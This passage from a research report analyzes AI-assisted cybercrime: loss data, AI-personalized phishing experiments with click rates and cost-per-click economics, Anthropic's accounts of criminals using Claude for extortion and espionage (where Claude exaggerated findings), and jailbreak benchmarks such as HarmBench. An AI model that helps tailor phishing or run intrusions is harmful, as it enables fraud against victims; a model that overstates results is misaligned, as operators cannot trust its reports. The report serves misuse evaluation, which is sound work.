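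Investment fraud, like ransomware, combines volume and tailoring. In many schemes, criminals send the same message to thousands of strangers, then spend weeks winning the trust of those who reply. A test that scored only the first message would miss most of the work that produces the loss.

At the other extreme, phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints, more than any other type, but were not among the ten categories with the largest losses. The tenth had losses of $282 million, so phishing and spoofing cost less than $1,500 per complaint on average. Some of this gap comes from how complaints are classified, because a phishing email that leads to a larger fraud may be recorded as that fraud.

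### NotPetya and Bybit

At first glance, the costliest incidents on record give the second premise some support. Cyentia Institute examined 103 extreme events from 2015 to 2019, with a median loss of $47 million and total reported losses of $18 billion. State-affiliated groups caused about a fifth of the events and 43% of the losses, or $7.8 billion. These groups usually choose particular targets, so one could read this as evidence that targeted attacks cause a disproportionate share of extreme losses.

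One campaign, NotPetya, undermines that reading. It accounted for $3.5 billion, nearly a fifth of all the losses in the study and about 45% of the amount linked to states. In June 2017, attackers whom the US and British governments later identified as the Russian military hid malicious software in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The software then spread from machine to machine, using passwords it found along the way and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Two non-Ukrainian companies, the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, lost computer systems around the world.

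The attackers targeted Ukraine and carefully prepared their break-in at one software supplier, but most of the extreme losses fell on companies they had no evident reason to select. A test of how well a model personalizes a message would have had little bearing on this attack. It was so expensive because it could spread without further human effort.

In a 2021 study of the 50 largest incidents with multiple victims, Cyentia Institute found that supply-chain compromises caused the largest share of losses, at $7.4 billion. Such attacks can cause enormous harm from a single point of entry, but they can also be very narrowly targeted. These figures are now dated, and Cyentia has since published a 2026 edition on the costliest 5% of incidents from the past five years.

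One costly targeted attack was the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. That is half the losses the FBI recorded from all business email compromise that year. The attackers first broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers from its reserves. They then added code to Safe's web page that activated only for Bybit. When Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, they gave the attackers control of the wallet that held the money.

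The NotPetya and Bybit attacks each came through a trusted software supplier, so a database could reasonably file both as supply-chain attacks. But NotPetya spread to almost any vulnerable machine it could reach, while the malicious code in the Bybit attack acted against only one customer. Loss data sorted by entry route or type of incident would hide this difference.

### Targeting and severity together

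Targeting and severity are separate properties, and each combination occurs in practice:

| | Usually small losses | Extreme losses |
|---|---|---|
| Volume or self-spreading | Phishing complaints to the FBI, under $1,500 each on average | NotPetya, $3.5 billion |
| Targeted | Business email compromise, with a median in the mid-$50,000s | Bybit, about $1.5 billion |

The lower left cell also holds attacks that are easy to overlook because they do little damage. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* (Hinton, 2026) reports that denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, made up 51.3% of the 8,257 incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency analyzed. Political activists aim many of these at particular organizations, but operators in critical sectors dismissed them as "noise". In a more elaborate case described by the insurer Resilience, criminals cloned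 the voices of a chief executive and a lawyer and persuaded a small firm's finance chief to wire money for an acquisition, but Resilience helped recover all of it.

The evidence therefore supports weighting misuse evaluations by severity more than by targeting. An evaluator who gave extra weight to every personalized attack would emphasize a lot of routine invoice fraud and overlook NotPetya. Targeted attacks are still worth testing because some of them cause extreme losses, and a test built from generic requests would probably not include anything like the Bybit theft.

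Ransomware can fit more than one row of the table. A gang may break in with a mass-mailed phishing email or a leaked password, then study the victim's files and finances before deciding what to lock and how much to demand. An evaluator measuring how much a model adds to that harm would have to test how well it helps after the break-in, as well as how well it writes the first email.

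## How much does personalization raise an attack's success?

In the largest field experiment on AI-personalized phishing so far, people who received an email tailored to them by language models were about 1.8 times as likely to click as comparable colleagues who received a generic one. Press and academic summaries give a higher figure, from 2.4 to three times, because they compare groups that differ in more than personalization. A much smaller experiment found that personalization raised clicks more than fourfold. Neither experiment tracked what happened after the click, so neither measured how much personalization raises the chance of a loss.

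### The Braunschweig experiment

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security, August 2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues assigned a simulated phishing email to each of 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They searched the web for each person's work address and found public information linked to 4,010 employees. The other 3,731 all got generic emails because there was no public information to personalize with.

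The researchers picked 100 of the 4,010 people at random to receive emails tailored by hand. They split the rest into three groups of about 1,300, based on the length of the profile a language model had written about each person. From each group they randomly chose 200 people as controls, who got generic emails. The remaining 3,310 got emails personalized by AI, mostly on academic themes such as conference invitations and offers to collaborate.

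Half of the generic emails were copies of a human-written password-reset notice, based on a template from the university's earlier phishing training. The other half were an AI-written invitation to a survey about communication at the university. A senior security researcher produced the hand-tailored emails and had the same web pages as the AI and seven minutes per recipient.

The reported click rates were 3.7% for the generic AI-written email, 4.1% for the generic human-written one, 10.0% for the AI-personalized emails and 24.2% for the human-personalized ones. The last figure is based on 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, all written by one author. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 34%. A skilled human clearly did better than these models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

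A week before the first emails went out, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming, linked to training material and asked them not to click on anything suspicious. This probably lowered the click rates. The university also put the sending server on its spam filter's whitelist, so the filter could not block any of the emails. This would have raised the rates, but perhaps only slightly, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested their attacks against it.

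### Three times, 2.4 times or 1.8 times?

BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a news page from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives a figure of three times in its headline and 2.4 in its text. The abstract by Czybik and colleagues on the conference website still has "almost triples". These numbers all come from the same data. Dividing 10.0% by the 4.1% for human-written generic emails gives 2.4, and dividing it by the 3.7% for AI-written ones gives 2.7. The paper also gives a ratio of 2.74, which matches the rate for all personalized emails, including the human-written ones, divided by the rate for all generic emails.

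The 10.0% rate for AI-personalized emails is a share of emails sent, but the generic rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the AI-personalized rate is 10.4%.

A more serious problem is that most of the generic emails went to people without public information, who clicked less. They clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails that reached them, compared with 5.9% for the controls who had public information. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. One possible reason is that more of the people without a public profile had dormant accounts. Whatever the reason, the fair comparison is between people who could have received either kind of email, and the appendix to the paper contains the necessary counts:

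| Length of public profile | Clicked on generic email | Clicked on AI-personalized email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 1.2 |
| All with a profile | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 1.8 |
| No profile | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | None sent | |

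The overall ratio of 1.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.25 to 2.5. AI personalization therefore very probably helped, but the randomized comparison doesn't support the headline figure of a threefold increase. By the same measure, human personalization raised the click rate about fourfold.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate personalization, because the emails also differed in subject. The personalized ones offered professional opportunities, while the generic ones asked people to reset a password or fill in a survey. A generic conference invitation would have been a better control. The choice of generic email can matter about as much as personalization. In 2024, two generic emails in the university's own training had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff.

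### People with long public profiles

In Braunschweig, personalization seems to have added little for the people with the longest profiles, even though one would expect an attacker who knows more about someone to write a more convincing email. They clicked on 6.3% of the personalized emails, barely more than the 5.6% and 5.3% for the two generic ones. They were also only half as likely as everyone else to click on personalized emails, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

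The study shows clearly that people with long profiles clicked less on these personalized emails, but the counts are too small to show that personalization fails on them. Only ten people with long profiles clicked on a generic email. The 95% interval for the ratio of personalized to generic click rates in that group runs from about 0.6 to 2.2, so personalization could have lowered their click rate or doubled it. The evidence that the gain was smaller for long profiles than for short ones is also weak, with a p-value of about 0.13.

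Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop to the models, which paraphrased and drifted from the subject when given a lot of material, so the finished emails contained fewer recognizable details. In 70% of the emails to people with long profiles, the most frequent words had almost no overlap with the profile's most frequent words, compared with 62% and 65% in the other groups. These differences are modest, given that the click rate fell by half.

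Another possible explanation is that academics with many web pages about them have learned to ignore unsolicited conference invitations, since they probably get a lot of them, but are no more careful than others about password notices. That would fit their ordinary click rate on the generic emails. Results from the human-written emails could help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't break them down by profile length.

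If the models were the cause, the protection is temporary. The model that wrote the emails had 14 billion parameters, small even for 2025, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in the researchers' small trial with volunteers.

A long profile also doesn't make someone a valuable target. The researchers measured length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and put anyone above 656 tokens in the top group. A historian with many publications would be in that group but might control no money. A clerk who pays the university's invoices might appear on a single staff page and be in the group with short profiles, where personalization more than doubled the click rate. Business email compromise often depends on finding such a clerk, so the subgroup result isn't evidence that valuable targets are safe.

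### A smaller experiment with much higher click rates

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (February 2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly divided 101 people into four groups. The control group got an email adapted from ordinary spam, and 12% clicked. The click rates were 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI had researched and written alone, and 56% for AI emails that people had checked and sometimes edited.

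The AI-written emails in this experiment were therefore about five times as likely to get a click as those in Braunschweig. Some of the difference comes from who took part and what they expected. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers through flyers and university email lists, offered them $5 and asked about their affiliation and field. They told the volunteers to expect "targeted marketing emails", so a message about the recipient's own research was not very surprising, whereas the Braunschweig staff were expecting fraud. The volunteers were two to three times as likely as the Braunschweig staff to click even control emails.

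A warning alone can't explain the gap. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) tested simulated phishing on 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry who didn't know about the experiment. About a third of the untrained employees clicked, and the rate was 7 percentage points lower among those who had received three emails about phishing in the previous weeks. If the warning in Braunschweig had a similar proportional effect, the rate for AI-personalized emails would have been about 13% without it.

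The studies also used different models. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o to collect information and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write, both among the leading models of 2024. The volunteers' answers also helped the system find the right person, and the researchers themselves judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. Better writing clearly can help, since the human author in Braunschweig got more than twice as many clicks as the AI with the same information. But even that author's click rate was only 24%, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the setting.

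All these numbers are imprecise because the groups were small. The published percentages are consistent with 3 clicks among 26 people in the control group and 14 among 26 in the fully automated group. That is a ratio of 4.7, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 14. This overlaps the interval from the Braunschweig experiment, so the two experiments may have measured the same underlying gain. The tie between AI and human experts is also weak evidence that they perform equally well, because the data would also fit a gap of more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

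The AI and expert emails that tied were also tailored differently. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, based on details such as current projects. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, in which a well-known researcher invited applications for an interdisciplinary project. Both approaches raised the click rate from 12% to 54%, so an email written for university researchers in general did as well as emails written for individuals. However, a formatting error complicates this result. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link ran on to the end of the message, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 who got the email as intended, five clicked, or 38%. The difference between these two groups could easily be chance, but it leaves open whether individual tailoring had an advantage.

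### How much detail helps?

A test of individual tailoring should vary the amount of personal detail and keep the author the same. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in a survey of 180 working adults in the US. Participants supplied facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each of them, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and chose what they would do with each one.

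When an email included only the name of their workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. Adding their name and job title raised this to 36.4%, and adding their responsibilities left it almost unchanged at 36.3%. Adding a colleague's name and a shared project raised it to 43.0%, about a third higher than with the workplace name alone. Only this highest level of personalization differed clearly from the lowest. These are stated intentions from people who knew what they were looking at, so the percentages don't show how often people would open the link in a real inbox. The gradual rise is still informative, because each participant judged emails at every level of personalization.

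Details that didn't fit made people suspicious. One participant, who didn't use lesson plans, noticed a reference to them. A third of the comments on personalization and relevance gave these as a reason for doubt. An attacker who collects information automatically will get some of it wrong, so the average effect of personalization includes both people the details convinced and people they alerted.

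A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, found a similar result. In a simulated campaign at a professional services firm, emails tailored to the organization led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual did. Both kinds did better than generic emails, but the generic emails were from past campaigns rather than a randomized control group.

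### Personalized political persuasion

Several large experiments on political persuasion found that tailoring adds little or nothing. In the largest, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

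The researchers personalized conversations by putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, by training models on conversations that included such personal data, or by using a second model trained on these data to choose the most persuasive reply. Averaged over all three methods, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and an instruction to use facts and evidence raised that to 10.6.

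Other experiments found no gain from personalization. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports no evidence that messages tailored to the recipient beat a single generic message. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Science*, describes the same result in separate experiments on AI conversations.

Some evidence suggests that personalization does help. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in four studies that political ads matched to the reader's personality worked better than unmatched ads. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes debates in which the model had personal information about its opponent. According to the summary in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% and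 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. These figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so they combine the effect of the personal information with that of the model's general skill.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that such findings conflict because the experiments personalize in different ways. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) warn against treating their null result as final. They tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later work to find some advantage from personalization.

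The political results are weak evidence about phishing, because personal details probably serve a different purpose in a phishing email. A campaigner uses age or party to guess which argument will appeal to someone, but the guess may be poor, or the same argument may work best for everyone. In a phishing email, mentioning a colleague's name or a current project makes the sender look genuine. The recipient only has to mistake the message for ordinary work, not change an opinion. This would explain why a correct detail helps and a wrong one arouses suspicion.

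The political research may be more relevant to frauds that involve a long conversation, such as many investment schemes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only matched debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers. The advantage came mainly from how much information the AI could supply, so a test that measured only tailoring would miss it.

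### What clicks leave out

A click is only an early step in an attack. In Braunschweig it led to a page about phishing, and in Heiding's experiment to a survey, so neither experiment measured how many people would have entered a password. In the Dutch ministry experiment, about a third of the untrained employees clicked and 22% entered a password, or roughly two in three of those who clicked. Baillon and colleagues didn't record the passwords, for privacy reasons, so some may have been false. Their email was also generic, and people who click on a personalized email may behave differently at the next step.

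A real password may still not give access, because many systems require a second proof of identity. Access to one account may not lead to money either. Heiding and colleagues calculate the expected revenue from an email by multiplying the chance of a click, the chance that a click turns into money, and the amount obtained. They found no credible estimate of the chance that a click turns into money, so they used rates from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. This roughly thirteenfold uncertainty is larger than the effect of personalization in either experiment.

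For the amount obtained, they used an average of $136 and assumed that it has no connection with the chance of success. This assumption matters a great deal when a few victims account for most of the losses. If p is the chance that an attack on a given person succeeds and S is the resulting loss, then the average loss per person attacked is

$$E[pS] = E[p]\,E[S] + \mathrm{Cov}(p, S)$$

where E is an average over the people attacked and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with more to lose are also easier to deceive and negative if they are harder to deceive. A study of click rates contributes to the estimate of E[p] and contains no information about the covariance. Suppose that people who can approve large payments are half as likely as others to fall for an attack. If they account for nearly all the potential loss, the product of the averages overstates the harm by a factor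 of almost two. It would understate the harm if attackers wrote their best emails for those people and succeeded more often.

The Braunschweig data can't show how click rates differ by people's jobs or by the accounts they control, because the staff council insisted that the researchers record clicks anonymously.

How much a higher click rate helps an attacker also depends on how many people the attacker can usefully deceive. If each recipient clicks independently with probability p, the chance of at least one click among n recipients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the 5.9% and 10.4% click rates from Braunschweig, personalization raises this chance from 46% to 67% for ten recipients, but for a hundred recipients it is above 99% with or without personalization. By this measure, personalization adds little for an attacker who needs any one account at a large organization, while an attacker who needs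 one particular person gets the full increase in click rate.

Recipients can also report an email, which lets the organization warn others and block the sender. Francia and colleagues found that as emails grew more personal, participants who wouldn't open the link became less likely to report them and more likely to just delete them. As a share of all emails, reports fell from about 25% at the lowest level of detail to 16% at the highest. If ten colleagues each got such an email and decided independently whether to report it, the chance that none of them did would rise from about 5% to 17%. That estimate is based on what people said they would do, but it suggests that personalization could help an attacker stay unnoticed even when it produces few extra clicks.

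## Has AI made attacks more numerous or better aimed?

AI has made attacks much easier to tailor, so criminals can now use tailored attacks on people who weren't worth the effort before. In the best-documented cases, attackers used AI to work on many victims at once, but people or simple internet scans still picked the victims. There is little evidence so far that AI has made attackers better at finding the most valuable victims. A single AI company reported most of these cases, and nobody knows how many attacks it missed.

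### When tailoring pays

A criminal who wants money should tailor an attack if the extra success is worth more than the extra work. Suppose tailoring raises the chance of success against one person from p₀ to p₁ and adds Δc to the cost. If a success brings in V, tailoring pays when

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > \Delta c$$

Success here means that the attack ends in money, not just a click.

This rule helps explain why most people never face an attack prepared for them. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even if there were two million attackers, the world's two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Attackers therefore need either a scalable method or a good way to find victims worth individual effort. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of someone's dog. This might open an occasional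 account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

Finding the right victims is also hard. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if the attack would work and would bring in more than it costs. If a fraction d of people are viable and the attacker needs a fraction T of attacks to succeed, then the signs used to choose victims must be at least T/d times as common among viable people as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed, that ratio is 500. Herley cites a ratio of about 14.5 for mammograms, which rest on decades of research and millions of examples. An attacker with a weaker test can still make a profit, but only by attacking the few people who look most promising, which leaves out most viable victims. Herley found that the share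 of viable victims worth attacking drops sharply as viable victims become rarer.

Criminals also have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the money and forward it by a method banks can't reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. Cheaper phishing emails would not increase the supply of mules. But this obstacle has probably shrunk since 2016, because cryptocurrency payments are usually irreversible. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported for 2025 involved cryptocurrency.

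### What a tailored email costs

The Braunschweig phishing experiment provides numbers for the rule. Its human author spent five minutes reading about each recipient and two minutes writing, or $3.50 per email at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an AI-tailored email at just under $0.03. For 4,010 emails, they spent $20 on web searches and estimated about $100 for 50.5 hours on a rented graphics processor. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a budget of $150 for 3,310 recipients, or about $0.045 each. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions here, and neither figure includes the work of building the system.

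An attacker pays for every email sent, whether or not it arrives. Per 100 emails sent, the human author got 24 clicks, the AI got 10, and generic emails to comparable people got 5.3. Each click cost about $14.60 with a human author and $0.30 with AI, so AI got nearly 50 times as many clicks per dollar.

That comparison is misleading for a valuable victim, because an attacker can't send the same person 50 emails and expect 50 independent chances. What matters then is how much each *additional* click costs:

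| Choice | Extra cost per email | Extra clicks per 100 emails | Cost per extra click | Pays if a success brings in at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-tailored instead of generic | $0.03 | 4.6 | $0.65 | $65 |
| Human-tailored instead of generic | $3.50 | 18.7 | $18.75 | $1,900 |
| Human-tailored instead of AI-tailored | $3.47 | 14.0 | $24.70 | $2,500 |

The last column assumes that one click in 100 leads to money, which is within the range of marketing rates that Heiding and colleagues used. It also assumes that generic emails are free.

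AI lowers the amount a success must bring in for tailoring to be worthwhile from about $1,900 to about $65, which makes a large part of the population worth targeting this way. But if a success would bring in $1 million, using the human author instead of the AI adds about $1,400 to the expected takings and $3.47 to the cost. The attacker then has no reason to care about saving $3.47 and should spend far longer than seven minutes on the email. A cheaper model therefore mostly endangers people with little to steal, while a model that writes better than a skilled human would endanger the most valuable victims.

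These figures are rough. Given the confidence interval for the human click rate, an extra click could cost from about $14 to $50. The $30 hourly wage is also a guess. A senior security researcher, like the one who wrote these emails, would cost more, and some criminals pay far less. The FBI reports that the gangs behind most cryptocurrency investment scams use victims of human trafficking as forced labor. At $3 an hour, a human-written email would cost $0.35, and each extra click compared with AI would cost about $2.30. AI saves these gangs less money per message, though it could still let them contact more people.

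By making tailoring cheap, AI also reduces the need to choose victims well. If the email were the attacker's only cost, a fall from $3.50 to $0.03 would let the attacker break even with one success in about 2,300 attacks, instead of one in 20. In Herley's example, the signs used to pick victims would then have to be only about four times as common among viable people, instead of 500 times. In practice, total costs would fall less, because the attacker still has to pay for mules, servers and the later stages of the fraud.

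### Recorded attacks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts of criminals using AI. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal found victims opportunistically, partly by having the agent scan thousands of internet-facing systems for weaknesses. Anthropic counts only the organizations affected, not all those the criminal tried to attack, so the success rate is unknown.

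After each break-in, Claude analyzed the victim's financial records to suggest a ransom, then wrote a tailored note that cited the victim's own figures and the regulations it might have broken. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, and in a few cases more. If all 17 organizations had paid a sum in that range, the total would have been between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. Anthropic doesn't report whether any paid. Most probably didn't, since 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's latest data refused, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

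This campaign followed the usual ransomware pattern of scanning broadly first and then working on targets individually. AI changed how much of that individual work one person could do.

The second case was targeted from the start. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack by a Chinese state-sponsored group on roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the attackers breached about one target in six. They stole data, but Anthropic doesn't estimate its value, and the harm from espionage is hard to express in money.

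Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle attack five to ten times as many organizations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. In the harm equation, AI mainly raised N, the number of attacks, within the class of targeted attacks, while the quality of the targeting still depended on the operators.

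AI can also replace training. Anthropic found North Korean workers using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretenses. They sent their pay home to fund weapons programs. Many appeared unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without Claude. Each fraud requires months of work for one employer, so the number of trained people used to limit how many North Korea could run.

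One case in the same report does suggest better aim. A criminal used Claude to analyze logs from password-stealing malware and profile the victims. This is the sorting problem Herley describes. If models can pick out the finance director from thousands of stolen accounts, they could raise the average value of a victim as well as the number of victims.

The evidence from 2026 is similar. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, many more people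 can now attempt attacks that used to require a professional team.

Anthropic chose these cases for their novelty. The company wrote in its 2026 report that they "aren't typical misuse", according to the Florida radio station WDBO. Anthropic also sees only what people do with its own models. The cases are good evidence of what attackers can do with AI, but they don't show how common such attacks are or whether the total has risen.

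### What banned users wanted from AI

A larger sample gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Some of the results also appear in Verizon's 2026 breach report. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so this sample isn't random either.

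About 67% of the users wanted help writing malicious software. Of these, 54 users, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 scored well above average on Anthropic's risk scale, and lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Spear phishing was about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users, so it did not indicate risk. The use of AI for phishing in general fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, while its use for exploring systems after a break-in grew.

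The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% over the same period. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds points for the user's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so it isn't a measure of harm. Because the points are added rather than multiplied, a user with working malicious software but no known victim still gets attention instead of a score of zero.

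Scoring users out of 100 is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it doesn't show how unequal the consequences can be. The espionage group got the maximum score, only about twice the average of 46.8, while losses from cyberattacks can differ by a factor of many thousands. The number of techniques a user tried was also a poor guide to harm. The espionage group used 30, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk users tried more than 30.

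Verizon's other findings on AI mostly concern speed. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (Verizon, 2026) states that AI has helped attackers cut the time they need to exploit a known software flaw from months to hours. This helps volume attackers in particular, because a flaw in a popular product exposes every organization that hasn't fixed it. The median fix took 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, so attackers who move within hours have weeks to look for victims.

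The rise in breaches that start with a software flaw can't all be attributed to AI. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for new flaws. Help Net Security notes that organizations were also fully fixing a smaller share of the flaws that criminals were known to exploit, 26% compared with 38% the year before.

### AI in the FBI's complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with an average loss of $20,699. The FBI labeled 22,364 of these, or 2.2%, as related to AI. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the total, an average of about $40,000 each and nearly twice the overall average.

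The higher average loss in AI-related complaints doesn't show that AI doubles the damage, because investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI, accounts for 71% of AI-related losses and 41% of all losses. Without investment fraud, the average loss is only slightly higher for AI-related complaints, at about $14,500 compared with $13,100 for all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average is $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall.

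The label is also unreliable. It covers any complaint that mentions AI, which could include one from a victim who bought shares in a fake AI company. It misses victims who never realized that a machine wrote the messages, and the FBI believes there are many. The FBI says investment scammers often use AI to produce thousands of conversations at once, each of which looks different to its recipient, so these attacks are both numerous and tailored. By comparison, business email compromise, the classic targeted fraud, led to only 135 AI-related complaints and $30 million in losses.

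Trends in the complaints can't show whether attacks have become more numerous or better aimed. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints about all crimes rose by 37% and losses by 59%, so the average loss rose by about 16%. In both cases the number of victims changed more than the average loss. But criminals can get more victims by sending more messages or by writing more convincing ones, and a complaint looks the same either way. The FBI also has no AI figures from earlier years for comparison.

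### The case for counting small attacks

Fraud against individuals is the best reason to keep measuring volume. Fraud of all kinds caused $17.7 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, across 452,868 complaints. If AI made investment fraud alone 10% more successful, losses would rise by about $865 million a year at the current scale, which is more than half the value of the Bybit theft, without any single case large enough to make the news.

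Individuals are also less able than companies to absorb a loss. In 2025, more than 12,000 people aged 60 and over each lost more than $100,000, which is above the $83,000 median of the corporate claims Verizon analyzed. A company can usually survive a loss of that size, but it may be most of a retired person's savings.

Dollar losses capture little of the harm from some crimes. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images of the victim. Among people who gave their age, the average reported loss was under $700. Measuring severity only in money would give these crimes almost no weight, even though the main harm is fear and shame. Those feelings also often stop victims from asking for help or reporting the crime.

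Under-reporting could change the ranking of crimes by total loss. Phishing and spoofing caused $216 million in reported losses, compared with $3 billion for business email compromise. If only one phishing victim in 15 complained to the FBI, while every company hit by business email compromise did, the true total for phishing would be the larger of the two. This assumes that unreported losses are as big on average as reported ones, which is doubtful because people have less reason to report a small loss.

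The FBI's figures understate the largest attacks even more severely. They put ransomware losses at just $32 million, from 3,611 complaints, because they leave out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. They also miss losses when organizations give no figure or report directly to an FBI field office. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone cost £1.9 billion by the estimate given earlier. The FBI's data therefore make crime look like a problem of many modest losses, while insurers' data show a few huge ones. This is partly because the two sources mostly cover different groups of victims.

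Existing average-case metrics don't measure high-volume misuse well either. An attack success rate of 40% on a refusal benchmark doesn't show how many people a criminal could reach with the model's help, or at what cost. For volume fraud, an evaluator would need to measure the cost of each contact, the number of conversations one person can run at once, and how many end in a payment. Human minutes per victim would be useful to measure for both fraud and targeted attacks, since a fall in that number is the clearest change in the espionage campaign.

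## Which evaluations report averages, and which look for catastrophe?

Public misuse benchmarks mostly report averages, in which a request to reproduce a copyrighted text can count as much as a request for help with a chemical weapon. Developers of the most advanced models also test for catastrophic misuse, but the published result may still be an average. Some definitions of catastrophe set a minimum number of deaths or dollars lost, and a theft of $50 million is too small to meet them.

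### How three benchmarks from 2024 keep score

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 "behaviors" that a model should refuse, from cybercrime to copyright violations. An attack method turns each behavior into one or more prompts, and the model answers each prompt once. For most behaviors, a second model labels the answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. The score is the share of prompts that succeed, and *HarmBench* ranks models by averaging that share across attack methods.

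The label mainly measures willingness. Faulty code still counts as a success if it is a clear attempt at what the attacker wanted, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safety training from its skill. The label does not account for severity, and 100 of the 510 behaviors are requests for copyrighted text.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that many supposedly successful answers were useless to an attacker. Their benchmark asks 313 forbidden questions, and a grading model scores each answer as

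$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

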